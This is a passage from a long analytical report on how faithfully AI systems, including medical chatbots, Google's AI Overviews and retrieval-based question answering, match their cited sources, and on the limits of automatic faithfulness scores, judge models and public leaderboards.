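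A search that returns the wrong patient's records can do more harm than one that returns nothing. *When Retrieval Hurts* (2026) tested this by having a model write reports on 100 chest X-rays after reading other patients' reports. A score that penalises both missed and invented findings rose from 0.20 without retrieval to 0.40 with relevant reports, but fell to 0.04 with mismatched ones. The model copied findings from the retrieved reports almost every time, whether or not they fitted the patient. If the same happens with text about diseases, a search for a very rare disease could be especially dangerous when it returns pages on a more common, related disease.

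### Real papers that do not support the claim

Doctors and patients also need to know where an answer came from. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) asked three models about three pairs of easily confused neuromuscular diseases, telling them to cite a PubMed number for every clinical claim but giving them no documents. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, but only 15.3% of the 577 PubMed numbers it cited belonged to papers about neuromuscular disease at all. Another 78.9% belonged to real papers from unrelated fields, so a doctor who checked only that each paper existed would have missed most of the bad citations. The remaining 5.9% of the numbers did not exist.

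The researchers then built a database of statements extracted from papers, each linked to its PubMed number, and had GPT-4.1 write answers from it. All 203 papers that these answers cited were in the right field. To check whether the papers supported the claims, the researchers had GPT-4.1 compare 200 claims with the abstracts of the cited papers:

- **Directly supported:** 106 claims.
- **On the same topic, but not stated in the abstract:** 92 claims.
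- **Contradicted:** two claims. One gave a figure of 6% for the prevalence of an antibody that the cited paper put at 4.2%.

The paper's abstract calls this "99% claim-support agreement", which counts every claim the source did not contradict. By the stricter definition of citation support used earlier, the figure is 53%. The full papers may support some of the other 92 claims, but this check can't show how many. The same model also wrote the answers and judged them.

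Ahmed and colleagues also describe DeepRare, a system for diagnosing rare diseases that searches for evidence as it works. Physicians rated 95.4% of its references as accurate, which is much better than citing from memory. Its remaining faults included invented web addresses and references that belonged to a wrong diagnosis.

Errors on well-documented diseases suggest what may go wrong even with good sources. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) sorted 59 expert-confirmed errors in answers about European heart guidelines. Wrong numerical thresholds made up 42%, changes to the strength or logic of a recommendation 24%, and fabricated attributions only 10%. The changes to recommendations resemble the strengthening that Mohammadi observed. A patient with a rare disease is less likely to have a doctor who would notice a wrong threshold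 or an altered recommendation.

No published study appears to have scored faithfulness by disease prevalence, so nobody has shown that models misreport a page about a rare disease more often than an equally clear page about a common one. The closest work measures accuracy. *MoBayes* (2026), for instance, divided 49 diseases into common, medium and rare groups and found that GPT-5.4 declined to diagnose rare cases more often, yet was less accurate on those it did diagnose. There is much stronger evidence that rare diseases cause problems when a model searches for sources or answers from memory.

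### Answers written for patients

Two studies from 2026 asked chatbots the kinds of questions that patients ask, but neither checked whether cited sources supported the answers.

*Evaluation of AI Chatbot Responses to a Standardized Patient Query* (2026) concerns MOGAD, a rare immune disorder that can inflame the optic nerve and spinal cord. On 24 May 2025, the researchers asked ten chatbots, once each, what MOGAD is and how doctors treat it. Seven neurologists rated the answers. The median ratings for the quality of treatment information ranged from 23 for Copilot to 50 for Grok 3, on a scale from 16 to 80. All ten answers were too difficult for a general audience by the usual measures of reading level.

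The neurologists also scored how visible and traceable the sources were. Perplexity got one of the higher scores, although it had confused MOGAD with unrelated terms such as "Monad" and cited irrelevant pages. The researchers note that an answer can score well on this scale by showing its sources, even if those sources are inappropriate. They also report switching off web search in every chatbot, which is hard to reconcile with their description of Perplexity's mistake as a retrieval error, so it is unclear which answers, if any, were summaries of retrieved sources.

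The study's finding that paid chatbots did better than free ones also calls for caution. With only six paid answers and four free ones, the reported significance level (P < .001) would be impossible even if every paid answer had scored higher than every free one. The analysis must have counted several neurologists' ratings of the same answer as separate observations, which makes the evidence from ten answers look stronger than it is.

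*ChatGPT Responses in Hard Flaccid Syndrome* (Abdessater, Sawaya and colleagues, 2026) covers a condition with far less literature. The syndrome leaves the penis semi-rigid when not erect, often with pain and sexual difficulties, and doctors have no standard guidelines for diagnosing or treating it. The researchers put 16 questions to ChatGPT on 27 November 2025 and again on 1 December, without deliberately using web search. Three urologists graded the answers and a fourth settled disagreements.

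| Grade | First time | Second time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and comprehensive | 7 | 10 |
| Correct but inadequate | 8 | 6 |
| Partly incorrect | 1 | 0 |
| Completely incorrect | 0 | 0 |

The answers rarely contained outright errors and more often left something out. Some also speculated about how many people have the condition, or implied more agreement about treatment than exists. They often included caveats about the limited evidence, but these may not have been enough to correct that impression. The urologists agreed only moderately with one another, as one might expect when nobody has established the right answers.

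The paper's breakdown by topic shows that at least three of the 16 answers got a different grade the second time, so its overall count of 14 unchanged grades can't be right. ChatGPT was therefore less consistent than that count suggests, and someone who asked on only one of the two days could have received a noticeably less complete answer.

Weber, Noll and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *MedBot vs RealDoc*. They took 103 questions from an online forum about rare lung diseases and gave GPT-4 documents from Orphanet, a database of rare diseases. Four physicians, who did not know that AI was involved, rated GPT-4's answers 4.24 out of 5 for correctness, against 3.70 for the answers that doctors had written on the forum. GPT-4 also scored higher for clarity, relevance and empathy. The study did not test GPT-4 without the documents, so it can't show how much they contributed.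 The physicians judged the answers against medical standards, not against the Orphanet text.

### How patients and parents use the answers

*Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases* (2026) surveyed 41 patients and 74 parents or guardians between November 2025 and January 2026. Sixty-three of the 115 had used AI for matters related to a rare disease. Of these users, 53 had looked for new treatments or clinical trials, 37 had asked for help with test results or medical notes, and 28 had used it to suggest a diagnosis.

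The survey gives most results as shares of all 115 people, including the 52 who had never used AI for this purpose, which makes AI's influence look smaller than it was. Thirty-seven people said AI had affected their medical decisions to some degree. That is 32% of everyone but 59% of users, assuming that only users answered yes. On the same assumption, about 40 of the 63 users had never discussed the AI's information with a health professional.

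Seven people reported harm, but the survey can't establish how often harm occurs, because it recruited through patient organisations, three quarters of respondents had a university degree, and some people may have acted on a mistake without discovering it. One parent noticed that a chatbot had misread a genetic report, calling a frameshift mutation a nonsense mutation. These are different kinds of genetic change, and a parent who didn't know that would probably have accepted the answer. Another described invented references that mixed up real authors, titles and journals.

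Some respondents found the tools valuable. One patient entered years of laboratory results and doctors' notes into ChatGPT, which named the disease that a specialist later confirmed. Parents described using AI to understand research papers and to ask questions that doctors had no time to answer.

Many respondents were careful. Several asked for sources and checked them, and one parent compared answers from two or more AI tools. Opening the source is the better check, since two chatbots may give the same answer only because both found the same page, as could easily have happened with bixonimania.

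## An audit of whether Google's AI Overviews match their cited pages

At the request of the New York Times, Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models, measured how often the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews supported the answers. The Times article appeared in April 2026 and also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* It reported that the overviews had become more accurate, but that the pages they linked to had become less likely to support them.

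### How Oumi ran the audit

The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). One question in the audit was when Bob Marley's home became a museum. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes the steps:

1. A program entered the question into Google through a browser disguised as an ordinary user's. If no overview appeared, it waited a minute and tried again, up to several times.
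2. The program expanded the overview, took a screenshot and saved the links. A second model turned the screenshot into text.
3. The program opened each link and extracted the cited fragment. Google's links usually point to a particular passage on a page, and Oumi kept only the overviews whose links were all of this kind and whose passages it could find.
4. GPT-5 compared the overview with SimpleQA's answer and decided whether it was correct. (Webb later calls this judge GPT-4.)
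5. HallOumi++, Oumi's own judge model, decided whether the fragments supported each claim in the overview.

GPT-5 judged only the answer to the question, while HallOumi++ judged everything the overview added. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an overview that gave Dick Drago's correct age at death but the wrong date. If the question asked only for his age, that overview would count as correct under GPT-5's test.

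Oumi ran the test in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google upgraded to Gemini 3.

### How the results fit together

Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but according to the Times, the share of correct answers that their links did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. Webb adds that 39% of the Gemini 3 overviews were both correct and fully supported, and that the fragments supported 67% of individual claims.

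These figures seem to agree. If 56% of correct answers lack full support, 44% have it, and 0.91 × 0.44 is about 0.40. But the match is partly luck, because the numbers come from two samples:

| | Gemini 3, main sample | Gemini 2, comparison | Gemini 3, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of overviews | 1,609 | 158 | 158 |
| Correct, with every claim supported | 39% | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 52% | 37% | 56% |
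| Incorrect | 9% | 11% | 6% |

According to Webb's figures, 37% and 56% are shares of all 158 overviews. Counting only the correct overviews, the shares would be about 42% and 60%. In the main sample, 630 of the 1,472 correct overviews (43%) had full support, and 0.915 × 0.43 gives the reported 39%.

The Times's wording therefore slightly understates the problem, and the trend remains after the correction. A rise from 37% to 56% is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 158 overviews. Accuracy within that group rose from 89% to 94%, a difference of only about eight overviews that could be due to chance, so the claim that accuracy improved depends on the larger runs.

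The main sample contained 4,876 claims, about three per overview. An overview fails if any of its claims is unsupported, so the share of fully supported overviews is much lower than the share of supported claims. If each of three claims independently had a 67% chance of being supported, all three would be supported only 30% of the time. The actual share was higher, probably because unsupported claims cluster in certain overviews.

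An overview can also fail because its links don't support a side detail, even when they fully support the answer. Oumi's chief executive asked the Times how anyone could know that an unsupported answer was true. That question applies to only some of the 842 correct overviews that failed, and Oumi has not said how many.

### Why accuracy can rise while support falls

A model can get better at answering questions without getting better at linking to the evidence. Gemini 3 may know more than Gemini 2, answer from memory and attach a link to a page on the right subject. The Times reported that Gemini 3, working alone, gave incorrect information 28% of the time in Google's tests. If that rate applied to Oumi's questions, memory could supply about 72% of the answers, and search would have to supply the rest of the 91%.

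The model may also use pages that it doesn't cite. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied other companies' chatbots, for which they had records of the search results. In ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported only by a page that the chatbot had retrieved but not cited. At least 15% to 20% weren't supported by anything it had retrieved. If Gemini behaves similarly, some of the claims that Oumi's audit found unsupported were faithful to a page that the overview didn't cite.

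Longer overviews would have the same effect. If each claim has an 80% chance of being supported, an overview with three claims passes 51% of the time and one with five passes 33%. Webb doesn't give the number of claims per overview for Gemini 2, so this explanation remains untested.

Retrieving the right page did not guarantee a right answer either. When asked when Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's website, which lists him, but denied the premise, answering that there was no record of his induction. Another overview gave 1987 as the opening year of the Marley museum, which opened in May 1986. One of its three links was a Wikipedia page that gave both years, so a reader who checked could have found support for the wrong one.

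Weak support matters most on obscure subjects, where the cited link may be the reader's only way to check a claim. On popular subjects, the next few search results may also expose an error. In Oumi's data, about 94% of the supported claims were in overviews that answered the question correctly, compared with about 88% of the unsupported claims. Finding a claim in the cited fragment therefore roughly halves the risk that the overview's main answer is wrong, from about 12% to 6%.

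Readers learn much less from failing to find the claim. In the main sample, 842 correct overviews contained an unsupported claim, but only 137 overviews were incorrect. Most failed checks would therefore be false alarms, which could lead readers to stop checking. A walker who opened the link for Skarn Fell and couldn't find the noon rule would not know whether Gemini had invented it or read it on another page.

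### Google's objections to the questions

Ned Adriance, a Google spokesperson, told the Times that the study had "serious holes". He objected that SimpleQA contains incorrect answers and does not reflect what people search for. Google prefers its own revision, a set of 1,000 questions introduced in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) to correct wrong answers and reduce the original's bias towards certain topics.

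Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two sets are within about 3% of each other. A better reply is that HallOumi++ compared the overviews with web pages, not with SimpleQA's answers, so errors in those answers can't explain the unsupported claims. But they could have made the overviews look less accurate. OpenAI estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's answers are wrong, which could account for up to a third of the 9% error rate.

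The complaint that the questions are unrepresentative is harder to answer. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* says that SimpleQA contains only questions that at least one AI model had failed, and that OpenAI designed it for models without web access. Ordinary searches are probably easier. The Decoder also notes that the audit did not test whether people would have found better answers in normal search results.

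The Times's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour is too high because it applies the 9% error rate to all of the more than five trillion searches Google handles each year, and many searches produce no overview. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found overviews on 13.7% of 55,393 trending searches. Applying that share to all searches would reduce the estimate to about seven million an hour, before allowing for easier questions.

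SimpleQA's questions also differ from the subjects in the earlier sections. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* lists politics, science and technology, art and sport as the revised set's largest topics, and dates, people and numbers as the most common types of answer. None of its listed topics is health or safety. A date has no season, dose or patient group attached, so the audit reveals little about whether summaries drop such conditions. According to *HalluLens* (2025), SimpleQA's answers are meant to stay the same over time. OpenAI's paper, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, counts Wikipedia as a source for about 3,500 of the questions. The facts are obscure, but most are covered in one of the web's best-maintained reference works.

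### Objections to the judge and the evidence it read

Oumi benefits from an alarming result because it sells the technology behind the detector, and Webb invites readers of the article to sign up for Oumi's platform. Oumi has not released HallOumi++, so outsiders can't repeat the test with the same detector. The article's headline puts the share of untrustworthy overviews at 50%, but by the article's own definition it is 61%, the share that failed to be both correct and fully supported.

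There is little published evidence that the judge works. Someone at Oumi checked its verdicts on 25 accurate overviews by hand and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. At three claims per overview, the sample contained about 75 claims, so 3% may be only two mistakes.

An older, public version of the detector did worse in an independent check. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, had people judge 100 statements from health overviews against the cited pages. The detector rejected 16 of the 67 statements that people judged supported and accepted three of the 33 they judged unsupported. If HallOumi++ made mistakes at those rates, the true rate behind Oumi's 67% would be about 86%. The newer detector is probably better and Oumi's questions were simpler, so the 86% only illustrates how much the result depends on the hand check.

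The restriction to fragment links also helped reduce the main sample to 1,609 of the 4,326 questions, and the excluded overviews may have had better or worse support. It also meant HallOumi++ checked answers against only the linked passages. If a passage gives a museum's opening date and the next paragraph gives its address, an overview that includes the address would have it counted as unsupported. The Times wrote that the linked *websites* did not completely support the answers, which is a stronger claim than Oumi's method can justify.

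Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing 98,020 claims with the full text of the cited pages. They found that 11.0% of the claims were unsupported, a third of Oumi's rate. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and gave conflicting information about 1.4%. Xu and colleagues could not read social media pages. If those pages supported every claim they might have supported, the unsupported rate would fall to about 5.3%. Most of the queries were about sport, entertainment and other news, so easier questions could explain part of the difference from Oumi's rate.

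The two audits are close, however, on the share of overviews that were fully supported. Xu and colleagues found every claim supported in 41.9% of overviews, and Oumi found the same in 43% of the overviews that were correct. Xu and colleagues split each overview into about 13 claims and Oumi into about three, so one unsupported detail lowers Xu's per-claim rate much less. The per-claim and per-overview rates can therefore give opposite impressions of which audit was more favourable to Google.

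Finally, nobody outside Google knows what text Gemini received. Oumi assumed it received the fragments and each page's title and address. Webb acknowledges that Gemini may also have read the rest of those pages, or pages it didn't cite. The audit therefore measured citation support rather than faithfulness to the text Gemini received. Citation support is the right measure for a reader who wants to verify an answer, but it can't establish whether Gemini made something up.

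### SourceCheckup: medical answers against their references

The main earlier test of medical citations is SourceCheckup, which Wu, Wu and colleagues described in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (*Nature Communications*, 2025). Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes an earlier version, which generated questions from Mayo Clinic pages for patients, UpToDate articles for doctors, and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. It then split each model's answer into statements and had GPT-4 check every statement against the sources given anywhere in the answer. GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of physicians more often than the physicians agreed with one another.

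The published study covers seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one. Xu and colleagues quote the 50% to 90% range as a share of *statements*, which would be a much worse result. Only one of the five models in the earlier version searched the web before answering, so the worst scores probably come from models that cited sources from memory.

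In one error from the earlier version, GPT-4 with search recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the patient in one direction. Its source discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send current both ways and use less energy. Support was worst for the questions from Reddit, where sources fully supported only 30% of the answers from GPT-4 with search, so the people least able to spot a mistake may get the weakest references.

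### Health overviews in September 2026

Agnoli and colleagues' study is the closest thing to an update, although it comes from a different team and tests Google. They collected overviews for 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. The public version of Oumi's detector classified 47.1% of the statements it could check as supported by the cited pages. Correcting for the detector's known mistakes raised the estimate to 56.7%, with a 95% interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no link.

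In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which did not appear on any of the cited pages.

| Study | System and questions | Compared with | Claims or statements supported | Answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | AI Overviews, obscure facts | Linked fragments | 67% | 43% of correct answers |
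| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews, trending searches | Full text of all cited pages | 89% | 42% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | AI Overviews, health | Full text of the pages linked to that statement | 47%, or 57% corrected | Not reported |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o with search, medicine | Any source in the answer | About 70% | Just over half |

Xu and colleagues' rate for health alone was 94.8%, but it isn't directly comparable with Agnoli's 57%. It came from at most 74 overviews, all for trending searches, whereas the HealthBench questions had a median length of 31 words and often described a particular patient. Xu and colleagues also accepted support from any page cited in the overview, while Agnoli and colleagues required it from a page linked to the statement being checked. The stricter rule matches how a reader would check a sentence by clicking the link beside it.

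Other products have scored better on other tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that, on a set of research tasks, the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI Deep Research and 94% from Claude with search. It also says that such tests can overestimate reliability, because 3% to 13% of the web addresses models cite do not exist.

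### Whether better support means a better answer

Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the links supported an overview and how well it met the physicians' criteria for accuracy and completeness. Overviews with no links met those criteria about as well as the rest. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) likewise found that chatbots that cited sources more often were not reliably more accurate, though it compared only six models.

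Amani and colleagues found that ChatGPT's individual claims averaged 3.47 on a five-point factuality scale when the accompanying citation supported them and 2.84 when no retrieved source did. Oumi's figures suggest a weaker link in the same direction.

Omission probably explains much of the conflict. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that the health overviews lost, and checking an overview's statements can't detect missing content. The overviews earned only 21.6% of the points for completeness. They also contained errors that could occur even in statements supported by the cited pages. Physicians had listed specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid for 2,065 of the questions, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions contained at least one.

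The overviews were also less likely to include any links when a poor answer could do the most harm. They had no links for 17.6% of the questions that Agnoli and colleagues classed as high-risk, such as possible emergencies, compared with 6.4% of the low-risk ones. Long questions explain much of this gap. Among single questions of 44 words or fewer, the shares without links were 7.5% and 4.3%.

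## What automatic faithfulness scores measure and what they miss

A medical question-answering system can get a higher faithfulness score without any documents than with them. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) compared five ways of searching 40,181 passages from medical papers. GPT-4o-mini answered 250 questions with the top ten passages from each method, then again with no passages. DeepEval, an open-source scoring tool, rated the faithfulness of the answers written from passages at 0.893 to 0.902 out of 1, and that of the answers written without passages at 0.978.

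Bal and Puhan explain that DeepEval counted a claim against an answer only if it contradicted the passages. An answer written without passages has nothing to contradict, so it scores almost perfectly. Elsewhere they say the score measures whether the passages support every claim. By that definition, the answers written without passages should have scored 0.

The difference affects one of Bal and Puhan's main conclusions. They told the model to use only the passages, and they credit this instruction with preventing invention whichever search method supplied the text. But a claim from memory that the passages don't mention would also have passed. The share of relevant passages varied from 0.671 to 0.852 between search methods, while faithfulness varied by less than 0.01. An effective instruction would explain that, but so would a score that rarely detects problems. Bal and Puhan do warn against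 relying on faithfulness alone, and their separate relevance score was much lower for answers written without passages (0.287) than for the others (at least 0.658).

### From an answer to a number

Most faithfulness scores follow the same procedure:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims.
2. A judge model compares each claim with the source text.
3. The judge labels the claim *supported*, *contradicted* or *absent*, meaning that the text neither supports nor contradicts it.
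4. A program averages the labels.

If an answer has *n* claims, of which *S* are supported, *C* contradicted and *A* absent, the two basic measures are

$$\text{support-based faithfulness} = \frac{S}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{contradiction rate} = \frac{C}{n}$$

A score that penalises only contradictions is 1 − *C*/*n*, which equals (*S* + *A*)/*n*. It therefore gives full credit for every absent claim.

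The two kinds of score can differ enormously. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *MedRAGChecker*, give a breakdown for one small medical model answering consumer health questions, with 12.3% of its claims supported, 86.1% absent and 1.7% contradicted. Support-based faithfulness would be 0.12, and a contradictions-only score would be 0.98. (Other tables in the paper put the supported share for the same model and questions at 70.3% and 82.5%, so the breakdown is better evidence about the scores than about the model.)

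ALCE, a benchmark that Princeton researchers introduced in 2023, applied the same idea to citations:

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{sentences fully supported by their cited passages}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that help support their sentence}}{\text{all citations}}$$

Suppose a summary gives Skarn Fell's noon rule and links it to both the club's notice and the hotel's page, which doesn't mention the rule. Citation recall is 1, because the two pages together support the sentence. Citation precision is 0.5, because only the club's notice supports it. The audits of Google's AI Overviews mostly measured something close to recall.

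### Scoring the Skarn Fell summaries

The faulty summaries of the Skarn Fell notice from the first section would score as follows with a strict judge:

| Fault | Wording | Support-based faithfulness | Contradictions-only score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Cross the gully only if it is free of ice | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Dropped condition | The gully is safe to cross | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Strengthening | Once frozen, the gully is completely safe | 0.67 | 1.00 |
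| Added claim | ...as it usually is until April | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Omission | The noon limit is missing | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The contradictions-only score detects only the reversal. It misses the dropped condition because the notice doesn't establish whether the gully is frozen today, so a strict judge would label "the gully is safe to cross" absent rather than contradicted. A more lenient judge might label it supported because nearly all of its words are in the notice, which would also raise support-based faithfulness to 1.00.

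Even the strict support-based score ranks the faults badly. The reversal, which could kill someone, scores the same as the strengthening, and the summary that leaves the walker on the mountain too late in the day gets a perfect score.

### How an honest answer can lose points

RAGAS, another open-source tool, scores faithfulness by how well the source supports an answer's claims. Mohammadi tested it on 20 chatbot answers, 15 of which he judged to contain an unsupported claim. RAGAS gave all 20 less than a perfect score. If anything below perfect counts as a failure, its results matched his on 15 answers, the same number as a tool that rejected everything. No other cut-off separated the answers with unsupported claims from those without.

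This happened because RAGAS counted everything the source did not state as unsupported, including advice, arithmetic on figures from the source, and "I don't have that information". Mohammadi doesn't call this a flaw, because the tool measures whether an answer stays within the source. But it makes the score unsuitable when the right response is to admit that the source doesn't cover the question.

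For example, the better answer to the walker who asked about snow repeats two rules from the notice, then says that the notice doesn't mention snow, reports finding nothing on current conditions and suggests asking the club. A scorer that counted the last three statements as unsupported, as RAGAS did with similar ones, would give the answer 2/5, or 0.40. "Turn round by noon. There is no snow on the north route" would get 0.50, even though the claim about snow is invented. Scorers could avoid this by not counting advice or admissions of ignorance.

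### One fatal claim among ten

Averages treat all claims alike. If a summary has ten claims, nine supported and one that could kill the reader, its score is 0.90. A *severity-weighted* score gives each claim *i* a weight *w<sub>i</sub>* according to the harm it could do:

$$F_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. With a weight of 10 for the fatal claim and 1 for each of the others, the score falls to 9/19, or 0.47.

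The choice of weight is a matter of judgement that no experiment can settle, and a weight of 100 would lower the score to 0.08. Adding ten harmless supported claims to the same summary would still raise its score from 0.47 to 19/29, or 0.66, without making it any safer. Failing any summary that contains a dangerous unsupported claim would avoid both problems, but someone would still have to decide which claims are dangerous.

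### Counting what is missing

Weighting does nothing about omission. Detecting a missing warning requires starting from the source. Someone who knows the subject lists the statements that a reader must not miss, and the scorer checks whether each one survives in the summary with its meaning intact:

$$\text{critical recall} = \frac{\text{critical source statements that the summary keeps intact}}{\text{all critical source statements}}$$

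If all three instructions in the Skarn Fell notice are critical, the summary without the noon rule scores 2/3, or 0.67, on critical recall. The reversed, dropped-condition and strengthened versions also score 0.67, because each changes the instruction about the gully. The summary with the added claim about April scores 1.00, so critical recall needs to be used together with strict support-based faithfulness. None of the five faulty summaries gets full marks on both.

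Results from Ji and colleagues suggest that answers can score well on faithfulness while omitting much of the reference content. On questions based on medical abstracts, one model's answers averaged 2.0 claims, of which 92% were supported, while the reference answers averaged 4.9 claims. Even if every claim matched one in the reference, the model's answers would contain only about two fifths of the reference content. Some of the missing content may not matter to a patient, so measuring critical recall requires a list of critical statements, not just a longer answer to compare with.

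The list takes work to write, and the people writing it may disagree about what belongs on it. What belongs also depends on the question. The water instruction is critical for someone packing a bag but less so for someone already at the gully.

### A separate rate for dangerous errors

MedRAGChecker avoids choosing weights by reporting contradictions separately for two dangerous kinds of claim, those linking a drug to a disease and those linking a drug to a harmful effect:

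$$\text{safety-critical error rate} = \frac{\text{contradicted safety-critical claims}}{\text{all safety-critical claims}}$$

Ji and colleagues tested small medical models on four sets of questions. The table gives the averages for three of the models, with GPT-4.1 judging the claims against the retrieved passages.

| Model | Claims supported | Claims contradicted | Safety-critical claims contradicted |
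|---|---|---|---|
| Med-Qwen2 7B | 68.1% | 21.8% | 29.9% |
| Med42 8B | 70.2% | 18.1% | 29.8% |
| Meditron3 8B | 58.2% | 20.6% | 41.8% |

In these results, the models contradicted their sources more often on safety-critical claims than on claims in general. Another table in the paper, which separates the results by question set, gives much lower safety-critical rates, from 5.9% to 12.7%. In that table, the safety-critical rate is higher than the overall rate in only 11 of 16 combinations of model and question set. Measuring safety-critical claims separately is a good idea, but these measurements are unreliable.

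MedRAGChecker can also compare claims with a knowledge graph, a database of known relations between drugs, diseases and side effects. One example claim was that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The text checker gave a 93% probability that the retrieved passages supported this. The database links aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a dangerous illness in such children, and gave the claim a score of only 0.05. Combining the two lowered the probability to 18%, and MedRAGChecker rejected the claim.

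That is a useful safety check, but it is partly a test of accuracy, so the resulting score no longer measures faithfulness alone.

Ji and colleagues write that the database "consistently reduces safety-critical errors", but it changed only the checker's assessments of the answers. A lower error rate could mean that the checker produced fewer false positives or that it missed more real errors.

Human labels could settle this, but the published figures are inconsistent. When the text checker and the combined checker disagreed on a claim, people reportedly agreed with the combined checker 69.8% of the time and with the text checker 63.4% of the time. These figures can't both be right, since a person can't agree with two conflicting verdicts and the percentages should therefore total at most 100%.

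The safety-critical rate is also narrow. It covers only drug claims that appear in the database and only outright contradictions, so it would not count a missing warning. An incomplete database can also raise the overall contradiction rate. One that covered 63% of the pairs of terms in the claims raised it by five points, which Ji and colleagues attribute to false contradictions, while one that covered 94% lowered it by four. A comparable database for mountain routes or wild mushrooms would probably have more gaps than either.

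### When the judge changes

All of these scores depend on a judge, and judges are least reliable on subtle faults. Mohammadi labelled three random samples of 30 question parts by hand without seeing the judge model's verdicts. In the first round, the judge only checked whether the model had answered each part and whether the source covered it. Its verdicts matched his labels on 28 of the 30 parts.

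He then added a verdict for answers that were right but included an unsupported claim, such as one stated more strongly than in the source. Agreement fell to 18 of 30, and κ, a statistic where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, fell from 0.89 to 0.45. Clearer rules raised agreement to 20 in a third round, and a stronger judge, claude-sonnet-5-5, reached 22.

Mohammadi attributes five of the 12 disagreements in the second round to his own mistakes and three to the judge, and considers the other four borderline. Telling a close paraphrase from a slightly strengthened claim is hard for people too.

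Changing the judge also erased one model's lead. With claude-haiku-4-5 as judge, the Haiku model handled 54% of question parts correctly and Llama 44%. With claude-sonnet-5-5 judging the same answers, Haiku scored 30% and Llama 32%, too close to separate. Haiku may have favoured its own answers in the first comparison, but Mohammadi thinks most of the change came from Haiku grading all answers leniently. The original difference was only just statistically significant, and both judges are Anthropic models. Still, a published ranking that relies on one judge could easily be this fragile.

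Ji and colleagues found a wider disagreement between two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which labelled the same claims against the same passages. The models agreed 96% of the time on questions based on medical abstracts, but 32% of the time (κ = 0.13) on questions that people had posted to a medical forum on Reddit. Their labels were therefore least dependable on the forum questions, which are the closest to what patients ask.

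Faithfulness scores also depend on the tool. For the same model's answers to consumer health questions, the score was 82.5% with MedRAGChecker, 74.9% with RAGAS and 70.8% with RAGChecker.

Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, proposes a test that needs no judge. A program generates facts, inserts them into document templates and produces questions with answers based on those facts. Researchers could generate a thousand route notices this way, each with its own turn-round time, and have a program check whether the right time appears in each summary. Strengthening would be harder to check because it can be worded in many ways. Roig claims only that a system that fails on such tidy documents will fail on real ones, not that success on them guarantees success elsewhere.

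### What the leaderboards rank

Two public leaderboards compare how faithfully models use supplied text. Vectara, a company that sells hallucination-detection software, runs one. It gives each model more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as medicine, law, finance, sport and technology, and asks for a summary of each article based only on its text. The articles range from news stories to technical manuals, and the longest have about 32,000 tokens. Vectara's own detector scores each summary, and the leaderboard reports the share that fail.

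Google runs the other, FACTS Grounding. Google DeepMind (2024) described the original version as having 1,719 examples, each with a document, instructions and a user's request. Three judge models from different companies first decide whether the response addresses the request, then whether the document supports the response. The documents are up to 32,000 tokens long, according to LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*.

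The scores below come from Vectara's relaunch of its leaderboard in November 2025 and from *The FACTS Leaderboard*, which Google published the following month. Both predate the current leading models.

| Model | Vectara: summaries that failed | FACTS Grounding: responses that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% | not in the top nine overall |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not given in the announcement | 74.2% |
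| GPT-5 | over 10% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% | 69.0% |
| Grok 4 | over 10% | 54.7% |

Newer and more capable models did not necessarily do better. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first overall on FACTS, which also covers images, web search and answers from memory, but it did worse than its predecessor at staying within a document. On Vectara's test, a small, cheap model had the lowest failure rate.

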